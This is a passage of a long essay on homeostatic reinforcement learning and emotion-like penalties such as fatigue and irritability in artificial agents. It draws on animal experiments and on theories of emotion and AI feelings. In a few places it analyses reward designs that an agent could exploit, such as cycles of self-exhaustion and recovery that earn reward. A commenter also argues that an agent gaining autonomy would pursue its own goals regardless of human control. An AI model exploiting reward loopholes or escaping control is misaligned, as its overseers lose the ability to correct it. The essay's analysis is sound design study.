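The path that reduces the drive fastest earns the most reward. Suppose the thirsty animal goes from 6 units of water to 10 in two steps, with γ = 0.9. If it passes through 9, it earns 15 + 0.9 × 1 = 15.9. If it passes through 7, it earns 7 + 0.9 × 9 = 15.1. If it first lets its water fall to 2 units and then drinks 8, it earns −48 + 0.9 × 64 = 9.6.

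Without discounting (γ = 1), all three paths earn a total reward of 16. The reward lost when drive rises is regained when it falls back, so the total depends only on where a path starts and ends. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a hill walk between two fixed points, where climbs and descents always add up to the same difference in height. An agent that didn't discount would have no reason to avoid a life-threatening deviation as long as it eventually recovered.

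Keramati and Gutkin offer this as an explanation of why animals discount future rewards at all. The algebra shows only that an animal has to discount if its reward is a fall in drive. An animal penalised for its level of drive could keep its deviations small without discounting. Keramati and Gutkin also say that their results hold for any form of discounting. With hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate falls with delay, the agent does still minimise a weighted total of drive, though the regrouping gives early deviations more weight than the agent's own discounting would.

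The 2014 proof covers paths that end at the set point. It also belongs to a theory in which the internal state stays still when the agent does nothing, so an animal could eat once and be satisfied for life. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, removed both restrictions by letting time run continuously and the body use up its resources. Their reward is the rate at which the drive is falling at each instant. If J is the discounted total of future drive, the value of a state becomes

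V = D + ln(γ)·J

Since ln(γ) is negative for any γ below 1, the path with the highest value is again the one with the lowest total drive, even if the path never ends. For γ = 0.9, ln(γ) is about −0.105, close to the −0.1 in the step-by-step version.

*Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of an agent of this kind in a square arena with two resources. The agent started with very little of either and did not know where to find them. At first it ran out completely, but by 8,000 steps it was keeping both close to their set points. The simulation shows that such an agent can learn, but Laurencon and colleagues did not test whether it learns better than one with a simpler reward.

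### Adding it to a task reward

A designer who wants a useful agent will usually combine a drive with some reward for work. How much the drive then changes the agent's behaviour depends on how closely its reward matches *potential-based shaping*. In this technique, the designer picks any function Φ of the state and gives the agent extra reward equal to γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state). Over a whole path these extras cancel out, apart from a term that depends on where the agent started. Shaping can therefore speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

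*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* credits Yoshida and colleagues (2024) with relating homeostatic reward to shaping, a technique for which it cites Ng (1999). The relation follows from the definitions. If Φ is minus the drive, the shaping reward is D(Hₜ) − γD(Hₜ₊₁), and so

D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁) = [D(Hₜ) − γD(Hₜ₊₁)] − (1 − γ)·D(Hₜ₊₁)

The term in square brackets does not affect the best policy. The remaining term is a level penalty with weight 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, rewarding drive reduction therefore changes the best policy only as much as a level penalty with weight 0.01 would.

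Suppose an agent can stay at its set point and earn 1 point per step for its work, or move to a state where the drive is 4 and earn 2 points per step. Under a level penalty, moving would give it 2 − 4 = −2 points per step, so it stays. Under drive reduction, it loses 4 points once and then earns an extra point at every step. With γ = 0.99, those extra points add up to 100 after discounting, so it moves and never comes back. Only an agent with γ below 0.75 would stay.

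A designer can compensate by multiplying the drive-reduction reward by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 in this case. The best policy is then the same as under the full level penalty. But the individual rewards become very large, which may make learning less stable. For example, the agent loses 400 points when it leaves the set point.

All this assumes that the agent can observe its internal state. If it cannot tell whether it is hungry, the same meal will seem to earn 15 points one time and lose 3 another, and the agent cannot learn to eat only when it needs to.

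The end of an episode also needs care. In a single-step episode, the reward is D₀ − D₁. Since D₀ is fixed, this ranks actions exactly as a penalty equal to D₁ would. In a longer episode, finishing with a drive of 4 earns the same total reward as staying at 4 forever. Shaping is usually kept neutral by setting the potential to zero once an episode is over. With a homeostatic reward, that would reward a starving agent as if its hunger had been satisfied when the episode ended, which is a bad idea if starving can end the episode.

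### What the theory explains in animals

Hull's theory dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, but critics found behaviour that it could not explain. Animals eat and drink before they have any detectable deficit. They also work for things that don't reduce any drive by themselves, such as a light that signals food. Reinforcement learning can explain both, because an agent that learns long-run values will act now to prevent a later deviation from the set point, and will come to value whatever reliably precedes a meal.

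The main example in the 2014 paper is alcohol, which lowers a rat's body temperature. In an experiment from 1980, rats received a distinctive cue before a daily injection of alcohol. Their temperature fell significantly on the first day, but this drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. The rats had apparently learned to warm themselves when the cue appeared. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that could respond to the cue by warming itself or by doing nothing. It learned to warm itself because the warming partly cancelled the cooling from the alcohol.

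An agent may accept a larger deviation for a while because doing so can reduce the total deviation over time. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an infection, in which a rise in body temperature helps the immune system recover. On this account, a fever does not require the temperature set point to change.

A harder objection to answer is that animals do not find food injected into a vein rewarding, even though it reduces the drive in Hull's theory. In a 1969 experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenter then disconnected that key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth in one group and through a tube into the stomach in the other. Only the animals that could taste the water took to pecking the yellow key. Taken literally, the drive-reduction formula predicts that both groups would.

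Keramati and Gutkin solve this by assuming that the brain calculates reward from an *estimate* of what food or water will do, based mainly on taste. Water that arrives through a tube has no taste, so its estimated effect is zero. It still enters the body, which explains why animals in related tests stopped seeking water after the same total amount, however they received it. This extra assumption fits the data but makes the theory harder to refute. It is complicated by a newer study, described in the 2025 review, in which mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated them better, so animals must also learn from the later effects on the body.

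The theory also reproduces four simpler patterns, provided that n is greater than m and m is greater than 1:

- Larger portions are more rewarding. Rats will press a lever more times for a bigger meal before giving up.
- The same portion is worth more to a needier animal. With the squared drive, one unit of water earns 9 points at 5 units and only 3 points at 8. Hungrier rats also press for longer.
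- One need reduces the reward for meeting another. Hunger suppresses sexual behaviour, for example, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.
- Animals prefer a sure portion to a gamble with the same average. At 6 units, a certain 2 units of water earns 12 points, while an even chance of 0 or 4 units averages 8.

The squared drive does not produce the third pattern because it simply adds the needs together. The pattern does appear with n = 4 and m = 2. Reducing a food deficit from 3 to 2 then earns 5 points if the animal has enough water, but only about 1.9 if it is also 4 units short of water. These patterns are fairly weak evidence for the theory, since many curved functions would produce them.

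Keramati and Gutkin's model also predicts that reward rises with portion size and then falls, becoming negative when the portion is large enough. Rival models that multiply need by amount predict that reward keeps rising. Keramati and Gutkin proposed this as a test but reported no results.

Animals sometimes eat much more than they need. To model this, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus T for each portion of very tasty food. With the squared drive and portions of size K, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). If each portion contains 3 units and carries a bonus of 6 points, an agent with a set point of 10 behaves as if its set point were 11. A task reward would also move a regulated agent away from its set point, much as it moved the peak of the quadratic penalty above the baseline.

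Keramati and Gutkin also used simulations to test whether an agent could learn to avoid dangerous states without first visiting them. They started 100,000 agents 30 units from the set point and let each move one unit at a time for 1,500 steps. On average the agents converged on the set point, and none strayed further than 61 units. Keramati and Gutkin take this as a sign that agents can stay away from a fatal limit without having experienced it. However, the reward contained no information about where that limit was. If it had been 50 units, at least one agent would have died.

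### When the need changes

When reward depends on need, an agent's stored values become outdated as its needs change. Suppose a hungry agent learns that the left-hand path, which leads to food, is worth 8 points. Once it has eaten its fill, another meal would earn it no reward, but the stored value is still 8, so the agent keeps going left until enough unrewarded meals have lowered the estimate.

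The obvious remedy is to make hunger part of the state, so that the agent learns one value for going left when hungry and another for going left when full. In 2011 Keramati and Gutkin pointed out that this guarantees the best policy in theory but creates far too many states in practice. With five needs at ten levels each, every location becomes 100,000 states. Neural networks reduce the problem by generalising across similar states. Moerland and colleagues describe a less demanding alternative, in which the agent learns separate action values for each drive and uses only those for the strongest one.

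Keramati and Gutkin also suggested a rough correction for habits, multiplying every stored value by the ratio of the new drive to the old one. An animal whose overall drive doubled would pursue all its habits twice as eagerly, including water-seeking habits, even if only its hunger had grown. They cite evidence that deprivation energises habits indiscriminately like this. But because a drive is never negative, this correction cannot make an animal want something it dislikes.

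*incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* describes a study by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge of rats that had never lacked salt. A small metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then the rats got a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. They hated the water and learned to shrink from the lever. Robinson and Berridge then put them into a state of salt deprivation. The next time the lever appeared, the rats jumped at it and gnawed it, even though they had not yet tasted salt while deprived of it.

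Salt suits this kind of test because laboratory animals get plenty of it in their food, as *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* explains, so experimenters can create a need the animals have never felt. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found a matching change in dopamine neurons, whose activity many researchers interpret as a temporal-difference error. When rats with normal sodium levels tasted salt, the neurons' activity fell below its usual level. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced higher peaks of activity than sugar did.

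### Separate values for separate needs

The blog essay *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* argues that such instant changes must come from a simple algorithm. Needs rise and fall all day, so a learning system that had to retrain after every meal would be useless, and even insects adjust their behaviour to their needs. The essay presents this as encouraging for AI safety, because if simple circuits can redirect an animal's learned behaviour from moment to moment, designers might be able to build AI agents whose goals are just as easy to adjust.

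The essay's proposal is to learn a separate value for each kind of reward, or *reward basis*, and to combine them according to current need. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, give the full model. The agent keeps one value function for food, another for water and so on, and trains each with its own temporal-difference error. When it has to choose, it adds them up:

V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

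Each weight m measures how much the agent currently needs that reward. Suppose the left path has a food value of 8 and the right path a water value of 6. With a hunger weight of 1 and a thirst weight of 0.5, left is worth 8 and right is worth 3. After a meal the hunger weight drops to 0.1, so left is worth 0.8 and the agent turns right without new learning.

The same sum explains the salt experiment. If a rat has learned that the lever predicts 5 units of salt and its weight for salt is −1, the lever is worth −5. Salt deprivation changes the weight to, say, +2, and the lever is immediately worth +10. This only works if the rat already kept a separate value for salt. Likewise, the designer of an artificial agent would need to decide in advance which needs might matter.

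Millidge and colleagues looked for signs of such separate values in the brain. They reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from a monkey that saw images predicting either juice or banana. Some neurons responded more to images that predicted food and others to images that predicted drink, as the model requires. They call the test preliminary, since it used data from only one animal.

The method is also limited mathematically, because the sum is exact only for the behaviour the agent followed while learning. An agent that wandered at random will have learned how much food it finds from each spot by wandering, which is less than it could get by heading straight for the food.

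More importantly for the two-sided scheme, a weighted sum can miss the penalty for overshooting. Keramati and Gutkin show that multiplying an outcome by current need is a linear approximation to drive reduction. This approximation works well for small drinks but not for large ones. At 9 units of water, with a set point of 10, the squared drive falls at a rate of 2 points per unit, so the approximation gives a 3-unit drink a reward of +6. The true reward is −3 because the drink overshoots the set point by 2 units.

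### Objections to the essay

Several commenters doubted that animals need a special algorithm. One asked why ordinary reinforcement learning could not treat an empty stomach as one more fact about the situation. The author agreed that it could, but replied that this would not explain how rats respond correctly to a need they have never had. Another thought the rats imagine tasting the salt and judge how it would feel now, which would be *model-based* learning, in which an animal predicts the outcome of an action and then evaluates it. The author considers this possible but unlikely, because the response seems too basic to need planning. The experiment fits both explanations, since both separate what the lever predicts from how much the rat wants the salt.

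The essay draws on *linear reinforcement learning*, in which an agent can blend two policies and get the best policy for a blend of their rewards. One commenter objected to mixing policies, rather than values, because a driver at a junction might want to turn left or right but never to steer halfway between. The commenter suggested that an agent should pick one policy and stick to it, and another replied that the brain appears to do this by suppressing the plans that narrowly lose. The essay describes the evidence for easy blending in large neural networks as speculative.

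One commenter also questioned whether there is always a set point. When an animal has little fat, its fat cells release little of the hormone leptin. Certain brain cells then become more active and make the animal eat, which restores the fat. Nothing in this loop obviously stores a target or subtracts a reading from it. The essay's author replied that the target is implicit in how the cells respond. Keramati and Gutkin similarly argue that one can describe any such balance of forces with a drive that is lowest where the system settles. The two descriptions may be equivalent for predicting behaviour. However, a designer can change a stored set point directly but would have to adjust the whole loop to move an implicit one.

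A commenter was less excited than the author about the safety benefits of adjustable goals, arguing that they help only while people control the agent. In the commenter's view, an agent that gains autonomy will pursue whatever mixture of goals it has at the time.

### Bodily needs and performance

Researchers have since applied the theory beyond small simulations, and the 2025 review reports agents that learn from images, control simulated bodies and operate in the real world. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) compared several homeostatic rewards from earlier studies and found that those based on the difference in drive performed best. However, in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation* (2025), Yoshida says it is unclear what kinds of learning such rewards make possible. Other researchers have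 proposed set points for savings and social contact, and *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) extends the approach to agents that respond to one another's needs.

Homeostatic reinforcement learning regulates a need inside the agent, and behaviour is whatever keeps that need satisfied. The emotional scheme instead regulates the behaviour itself, specifically the agent's performance. An animal can keep its water at the set point by drinking ten times on a hot day and twice on a cold one, but a packer with a two-sided penalty has to fill about 100 boxes on both days.

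A need also carries over from one moment to the next and usually drains by itself, so an agent at its set point has to keep acting to stay there, whereas a count of boxes restarts from zero each shift. If a designer treated output per shift as the internal state, the packer could accept a temporary penalty in exchange for a permanent rise in output, much as it could with a moving baseline. Lasting restraint would require a level penalty or a much larger weight on the drive.

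Fatigue would fit homeostatic reinforcement learning more naturally as a need for rest. Work would drain the packer's energy, and resting would earn reward by restoring it. The packer would then slow down when it was tired, but nothing would keep it to 100 boxes, and a larger battery would let it pack more. Laurencon and colleagues included two kinds of fatigue in their 2024 agent, one from moving and one from lack of sleep, but neither counted toward the drive. Instead, as fatigue passed certain thresholds, the agent could not run, then could not walk, and finally could only sleep.

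## Whether emotions are error signals

In a homeostatic agent, a programmer specifies the set point as a number, so everyone can agree on what the error is. Anger has no known set point. A designer who models a penalty on a human emotion therefore relies on a theory of what emotions do. The theory has three premises: an emotion registers a deviation from some standard, the deviation feels bad, and the bad feeling leads to behaviour that reduces the deviation.

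Thirst fits all three. Grief fits the first two at best, since nothing a mourner does will bring back the dead. Joy doesn't seem to fit any of them. The dispute is over how many emotions resemble thirst, and whether fatigue and irritability do.

### Emotions as the errors of governors

Slime Mold Time Mold applies the theory to every emotion, more or less by definition. In *The Mind in the Wheel*, an emotion is the error signal of a *governor*, a biological control system that works through behaviour. The bloggers count something as an error signal if successful behaviour drives it to zero. The thirst governor, for example, measures how concentrated the blood is and compares this with a target of roughly 280–295 milliosmoles per kilogram. Thirst falls to zero when drinking brings the concentration to its target. The body also regulates copper in the blood, but without any behaviour, so no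 emotion goes with it.

By this definition, pain, sleepiness and the need to urinate are emotions, just as fear and shame are. Happiness is not an emotion, because people don't try to get rid of it.

Some variables need both an upper and a lower limit. The bloggers give body temperature two governors, one whose error is feeling cold and one whose error is feeling hot. They cite Powers (1973), who wrote that a neural comparator can detect error in only one direction. They add that a sick person can feel hot and cold at once, which a single governor could not produce. Hunger and fullness form another pair. A full bladder has no opposite signal, since a bladder cannot be too empty.

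The two-sided scheme pairs fatigue with irritability, like hot and cold, and ties both to performance. Slime Mold Time Mold's series does not pair them. It treats tiredness as an error that rest corrects, and anger as probably an error in some social variable, like loneliness and guilt. A person can feel either one without the other. A designer can still base both penalties on one count of boxes, but hot and cold are a better biological precedent for that than fatigue and anger.

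Since a person has many governors and only one body, the governors have to compete. Slime Mold Time Mold suggests that they vote for actions that would reduce their errors, and that the action with the most votes wins. For example, an imaginary person named Julie has an unusually weak fatigue governor, so she stays up until she practically collapses. Another, Mark, has an unusually strong anger governor, which wins almost every vote.

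Suppose that in an average person, tiredness like Julie's would produce 60 votes for going to bed, against 50 for watching a film. If Julie's fatigue governor has half the usual weight, going to bed gets only 30 votes and she watches the film. An artificial packer whose fatigue weight is too low has the same problem.

The bloggers present the voting system as speculation, and they admit that curiosity may be an exception to their theory. Acting on curiosity often makes a person more curious, so curiosity does not look like an error that behaviour removes. They suggest it may instead be a special drive that votes for whatever the governors find hardest to predict.

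### Anger that feeds itself

In *Re SMTM*, Byrnes objects that angry people don't generally act to reduce their anger, and tend instead to think of more reasons to be angry. Sad people look for reasons to be sad, and anxious people ruminate on how everything will go wrong. This is a serious problem for the theory because anger fails the bloggers' own test for an error signal, and irritability is presumably a mild form of anger.

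A defender could reply that a man who lists his grievances is preparing for a confrontation that will end them, or that brooding is a malfunction. Slime Mold Time Mold describes an old thermostat whose temperature sensor is a metal coil. If somebody ties a string around the coil so that it always reads 60 °F, the furnace will run until it breaks, however hot the house gets. Rumination might similarly keep a person's sense of injury high. But then both calming down and brooding would count as evidence for the theory, and it is hard to see what would count against it.

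An engineer would have to avoid building an agent that broods. Suppose an irritable agent searches its records for other failures, and each search raises its irritability by 20%. A signal of 10 becomes 12, then 14.4, and keeps growing. Searching the records cannot raise a penalty that depends only on the number of boxes packed, but it might raise one based on the agent's own estimate of how badly things are going, because what the agent attends to can change that estimate.

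### Happiness, pleasure and set points

The bloggers anticipated the objection that happiness is obviously an emotion. They reply that scientific revolutions often change what words mean, as when Copernicus classified the Earth as a planet, which must have sounded absurd at the time. Byrnes is not satisfied with this reply and points out that most people would call the need to urinate a feeling, not an emotion.

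The disagreement about pleasure matters more for design. According to Slime Mold Time Mold, people feel happiness when a governor corrects an error, and large, sudden corrections produce the most. Their example is a freezing, hungry hiker who reaches a lodge with a fire and a feast. Happiness then fades, and they think its function is to signal whether to keep current strategies or explore new ones.

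Byrnes thinks this confuses happiness, which is a mood, with pleasure, which is a feeling. He also doubts that pleasure always comes from correcting an error. If it did, enjoying a joke would mean correcting a shortage of laughter, and enjoying a beautiful view would mean correcting a shortage of beautiful views. He prefers to describe pleasure as a signal that something good is happening, with correcting an imbalance as one important case.

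Using the bloggers' happiness as a reward would encourage an agent to exhaust itself over and over. In their account happiness can never go below zero, so errors don't subtract from it. Suppose an agent's drive rises from 0 to 16 as it exhausts itself and falls back to 0 as it rests. Without discounting, drive-reduction reward adds up to −16 + 16 = 0. If only the recovery counts, the agent gets 16 points per cycle. The bloggers avoid this problem for people by saying that happiness does not drive behaviour directly.

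Finally, Byrnes objects that the body's regulators seldom look like thermostats. The hunger cells that respond to leptin also respond to one hormone from an empty stomach and another from a full gut. Besides making a person hungry, their output affects pain tolerance and how much energy the body spends on keeping warm. Byrnes accepts that this is feedback control, but he cannot find a clear set point, comparator or error signal in it. If he is right, there may be no human set point for a designer to copy.

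### Regulators that train behaviour

Byrnes agrees that people have innate drives, but in his alternative the brain's regulators contribute to a reward signal rather than voting for voluntary actions. Reinforcement learning then uses that signal to train the person's behavior.

A full bladder triggers reflexes, produces a conscious sensation and makes it hard to think about anything else. The sensation is unpleasant and relief is pleasant, so the person learns to look for a bathroom.

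Some of these effects can conflict, which helps to explain rumination. An anxious person finds it unpleasant to think about what might go wrong, which discourages the thought, but an involuntary attention signal keeps bringing it back.

Slime Mold Time Mold argues against building a theory of the mind on value, because a glass of water is worth a great deal in the desert and very little beside a lake. Byrnes sees no paradox in this, since a learning system can assign the same drink different values depending on need.

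Byrnes also argues from planning. He sometimes doesn't drink because he doesn't want to need a bathroom later. His bladder governor has no error at that moment, so it is unclear why it would have any influence. Slime Mold Time Mold's answer is that governors predict, so the pain governor can vote against touching a hot stove before anything hurts. Byrnes allows that he may have misunderstood this part of the theory. His other argument, that people learn a great deal that serves no particular governor, such as how to spell, is harder to answer.

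Byrnes's account fits the two-sided scheme better than the governor theory does, because a penalty subtracted from reward is a simple regulator that feeds a reward signal. But the penalty reproduces only one of the bladder's effects. The agent will not sense its fatigue unless the designer includes the signal in its observations, and nothing forces the agent to attend to the problem.

Neither theory establishes that people have a fatigue regulator or an anger regulator of the required kind. The bloggers propose finding regulators through experiments, such as testing whether people prefer iodised salt to ordinary salt. Byrnes replies that the two salts might taste slightly different, and one might remind people of a favourite pizza. Even if people wanted iodised salt more when they lacked iodine, they could have learned from experience that it makes them feel better. He would be convinced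 if experimenters identified a specific group of brain cells with a plausible function and confirmed its connections and effects. His two examples are the hunger cells and a circuit for loneliness in rodents.

### Feeling good and easing off

The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier proposed in 1990 that feelings depend on the rate of progress towards a goal, not the distance left. In their theory, one feedback loop compares where a person is with where she wants to be. Another compares how fast she is closing the gap with how fast she expects to close it, and she feels the result.

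Suppose a packer plans to fill 100 boxes in ten hours, or 10 an hour. After four hours she has filled 40. She is still 60 boxes short of her goal, but she is on pace and has no reason to feel bad. If she were filling only 6 an hour, she would feel frustrated and try harder. If she were filling 14, she would feel pleased and ease off, perhaps turning to another job she had neglected. Carver and Scheier call this easing off *coasting*.

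Coasting corrects an excess without any penalty. A fast packer and a slow one both return to the planned pace, but only the slow one feels bad while doing so. If people regulate their effort like this, they don't need a fatigue penalty to keep them from overshooting a goal. They do get tired, but tiredness would be a separate limit. The Chilean salespeople who slowed down as they neared their monthly goal may have been coasting, although their commission scheme could also explain some of the slowdown.

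The theory can be turned into a simple rule for effort:

new pace = pace − k × (pace − expected pace)

With k = ½, a packer filling 14 boxes an hour slows to 12 and then 11, while one filling 6 speeds up to 8 and then 9. An engineer could program this rule directly, but it is harder to get an agent to learn it from a reward. If the agent received its good feeling as a reward, it would learn to pack even faster, because the reward comes from beating the expected pace. The good feeling has to reduce effort directly or free the agent to work on something else, and a robot that only packs has no other work to do.

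The rule also depends on the expected pace staying fixed. With a moving baseline, if the packer got used to filling 14 boxes an hour, 10 would start to feel like failure.

*Why Learning Requires Feeling* (Berg, 2026) cites two later theories that also connect feeling with rates of change. Joffily and Coricelli (2013) link positive feeling to a fall in *free energy*, a quantity related to prediction error, and Van de Cruys (2017) links feeling to how fast prediction error is changing.

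### Happiness as a good surprise

*A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) defines an agent's happiness as its temporal-difference error. The agent is happy when the error is positive and unhappy when it is negative. The error depends on the agent's estimate of future reward, which may be wrong.

"A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents" divides happiness into *payout*, the difference between the reward the agent got and the reward it expected, and *good news*, the change in the reward it expects later. In the paper's example, Mary gets an unexpected free drink on a plane just before the pilot announces that the engines have failed. Suppose she valued her future at 100, the drink is worth 1, and the announcement lowers her estimate to 20. Ignoring discounting, her payout is +1 and her good news is −80, so her happiness is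 −79 even though she enjoys the drink.

One reason not to equate happiness with reward is that a designer can add the same number to every reward without changing the problem in any important way. If reward were happiness, an extra 1,000 points per step would make an agent much happier without changing its behavior. The temporal-difference error avoids this objection because the extra points stop affecting it once the agent has come to expect them.

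Daswani and Leike also prove that an agent that knows its environment perfectly has an average happiness of zero, because good and bad luck cancel out and none of its surprises come from ignorance. They connect this with findings that people often return to their usual level of happiness after events such as winning the lottery. They acknowledge that their definition does not explain why some people's usual level is higher than others'.

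The evidence from humans is inconclusive. Daswani and Leike used data from a smartphone experiment by Rutledge and colleagues, in which 18,420 people made 30 choices between a guaranteed reward and a gamble, and rated their happiness every two or three choices. The average correlation with these ratings was 0.56 for the temporal-difference model, 0.60 for Rutledge and colleagues' model and 0.59 for a model that simply added up rewards. The average reward in this game was close to zero, so a large reward was also a pleasant surprise, and the data could not separate the effect of reward from the effect of surprise.

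### The conflict of sign

Daswani and Leike, like Carver and Scheier, treat beating expectations as good, whereas the two-sided scheme penalizes it. The table compares what happens when an artificial packer that expects to fill 100 boxes and earn 100 points fills 140 boxes or 60. Its fatigue weight is 2 and its irritability weight is 1.

| Signal | 140 boxes | 60 boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal-difference error, task reward only | +40 | −40 |
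| Two-sided penalty | 80 | 40 |
| Temporal-difference error, penalty included | −40 | −80 |
| Carver and Scheier's theory | feels good, eases off | feels bad, tries harder |

Fatigue turns the good surprise in the first row into a bad one only if its weight is above 1. With a weight of 0.5, the temporal-difference error for 140 boxes would still be +20, so the packer would learn to overshoot.

Once the penalty is part of the reward, the learning algorithm treats 60 points as worse than 100 and learns without conflict. But the scheme conflicts with the psychology it is supposed to copy. People usually feel pleased when they do better than expected, and Carver and Scheier explain how they can slow down anyway. A scheme closer to their theory would not penalize the good surprise, but would use it to reduce the agent's effort.

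### Emotions that divide up time

In *Emotions as Abstract Evaluation Criteria in Biological and Artificial Intelligences*, Gros (2021) proposes that emotions help an agent decide how to spend its time. His agent chooses between games such as chess and Go. After each game, a program classifies it as satisfying, challenging or boring. A game might count as boring if the agent's estimated chance of winning stayed above 70% throughout. The same test works for any game in which the agent can estimate its chance of winning.

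The agent has a *character*, which is the mix of emotions it aims for. It chooses how often to play each game to bring its actual mix as close to that target as possible. Suppose the target is 40% satisfaction, 40% challenge and 20% boredom. If Go gives 30%, 60% and 10%, and chess gives 50%, 20% and 30%, playing each half the time produces exactly the target.

Luck can push the agent off this mix for a while. After a run of weak opponents it will have had too much boredom, and the shortage of challenge drives it towards harder games. This is a kind of feedback control in which the error is the departure from the target mix, not any one emotion. Boredom has a target of 20%, so an agent that was never bored would also have an error to correct. In the governor theory, by contrast, successful behaviour brings every emotion to zero.

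This suggests another way to stop an agent from doing too much of one thing. Gros considers treating the desire to earn rewards as another emotion with its own target frequency. Such an agent would seek out profitable work some of the time and then move on, without a penalty on any particular amount of profit. But the target limits how often the agent has a certain kind of experience, not how much it produces, so it could still fill 1,000 boxes in the time it gives to packing. Gros says detailed ways of testing the theory have yet to be developed, and he does not claim that his example matches specific processes in the brain.

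### Basing alignment on human affect

In *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, Sennesh and Ramstead (2025) want AI agents to model how people's feelings arise. They argue that behaviour alone cannot reveal what a person values, because people act on both their values and their beliefs. A man who walks past a restaurant may dislike the food or think the place is closed.

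They start with a much simpler animal, the roundworm *C. elegans*. A worm finds food by *taxis*, which means moving in response to a gradient, such as a smell that gets stronger. Some of its sensory neurons appear to respond to relative changes in concentration. In symbols,

signal = rate of change of log(concentration)

If the concentration doubles from 10 to 20, its logarithm rises by about 0.69, the same as when it doubles from 100 to 200. If the worm goes past the richest spot, the concentration falls and the signal turns negative. Sennesh and Ramstead suggest that feelings evolved from a system like this, which came to track the body's internal condition as well as the outside world.

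Their signal closely resembles drive-reduction reward. If drive is minus the logarithm of the concentration, each signal is the fall in drive from one moment to the next. It therefore has the same weakness when used as a restraint, because the worm gets no further penalty for staying in a poor spot as long as its needs stay the same.

Sennesh and Ramstead describe how to simulate and compare different controllers but report no simulation results. They chose the worm partly because it does not learn to associate events across time, which makes its responses easier to interpret. People learn such associations constantly, and a model of human feelings would also have to include bodily needs and social understanding that the worm lacks. Even if the hypothesis is right, it supports building AI systems that understand human feelings but does not imply that designers should give those systems fatigue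 or irritability of their own.

### A penalty, a label and a feeling

The word "irritability" can refer to three different things in an artificial agent:

- A numerical penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from reward.
- A state labelled as an emotion is a variable that affects behaviour somewhat as the emotion would, such as the boredom score of Gros's agent.
- A felt state is an experience, so there is something unpleasant about being in it.

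An agent can be penalized without having a lasting emotional state, because the penalty may affect only its training. It can also have a state that works like an emotion without feeling anything. Renaming the variable "irritability" to "variable 7" would not change how the agent learns or behaves. Gros says that artificial emotions could serve the same functions as human ones without feeling the same, and Daswani and Leike set aside the question of whether an agent experiences its happiness.

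Berg rejects this separation and argues that good and bad feelings are identical to *goal-relative prediction error*, the signal of whether an outcome moved a learning system towards or away from its goals. In his view, a system needs the direction of an error as well as its size to learn, and that direction cannot be separated from how it feels. He compares this with the discovery that heat is molecular motion, which left scientists no reason to treat heat as something extra.

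Berg's evidence comes mostly from studies of human brains. In one experiment, participants received the same painkiller and the same painful heat throughout. Expecting relief doubled the drug's benefit, and expecting harm eliminated it. Berg also notes that damage to the insula, a brain region that tracks the state of the body, impairs both people's feelings and their ability to sense that state. These findings show that evaluation and feeling are closely connected in creatures that already have feelings, but not that a program performing a similar calculation has feelings.

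The argument from direction is also weak because a negative gradient does not mean that things are going badly. In a neural network, the sign of each gradient shows whether increasing a connection's weight would increase or decrease the error, and a single mistake normally produces positive gradients for some connections and negative ones for others. Minimising the error also produces exactly the same updates as maximising its negative. It therefore isn't clear why one description should imply more suffering than the other, which weakens Berg's worry that training may be mostly unpleasant because it works by reducing error.

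On Berg's account, a simple thermostat feels nothing, because it evaluates the temperature but does not learn. Byrnes reads Slime Mold Time Mold as suggesting that feedback loops could make suffering possible. He disagrees, and asks whether the bloggers would extend moral concern to a thermostat.

These views imply different things for an agent trained on penalties. Suppose jams outside the packer's control make it alternate between 60 and 140 boxes. With the same weights as before, it earns 20 points on one shift and 60 on the next, an average of 40, compared with 100 for a baseline shift. If it expects 40 points each time, its temporal-difference errors are −20 and +20. By Daswani and Leike's definition, its average happiness is zero, even though it is penalized on every shift. Adding 1,000 points to every shift would not change those errors once the agent had adjusted its expectations.

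Berg would probably judge the packer differently. He says an agent can expect a large penalty, receive it and still feel bad, because the outcome thwarts its goal. The temporal-difference error, which is his example of the evaluation that learning needs, is zero in that case. To be consistent, he would have to measure feeling against the agent's goal rather than its forecast. A packer that was still learning might then feel bad on every shift away from its baseline, however familiar the penalties had become.

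An agent can also be unhappy without being penalized. Daswani and Leike show that an agent that knows the value of the best policy but follows a worse one cannot have positive happiness on average. For example, if an agent knows it could earn 100 points per shift but tries something worth 60 on a tenth of its shifts, its average happiness is −4. A designer could keep an agent's forecasts too low so that every outcome was a good surprise, but the agent would then learn little and act badly.

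If Berg is right, a packer that stopped learning when its training ended would feel nothing, even if its program went on calculating fatigue. Berg makes a possible exception for large language models, which can adapt to new information in a conversation without changing their stored parameters. If that counts as learning, they could have feelings while people are using them.

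## What fatigue and irritability respond to

In the two-sided scheme, performing above the baseline produces fatigue and performing below it produces irritability. Experiments on people, rats and mice can test whether these are the real triggers. They also show that tired or frustrated animals don't always return to their usual performance.

### Fatigue as a spent resource

The most familiar explanation of fatigue is that work uses up a resource and rest restores it. For mental work, the best-known version is *ego depletion*, the theory that concentration and self-control draw on a limited metabolic resource. Under this theory, a packer who checks every label against a complicated list would use up the resource faster than one who packs identical boxes, even if both fill 100 boxes.

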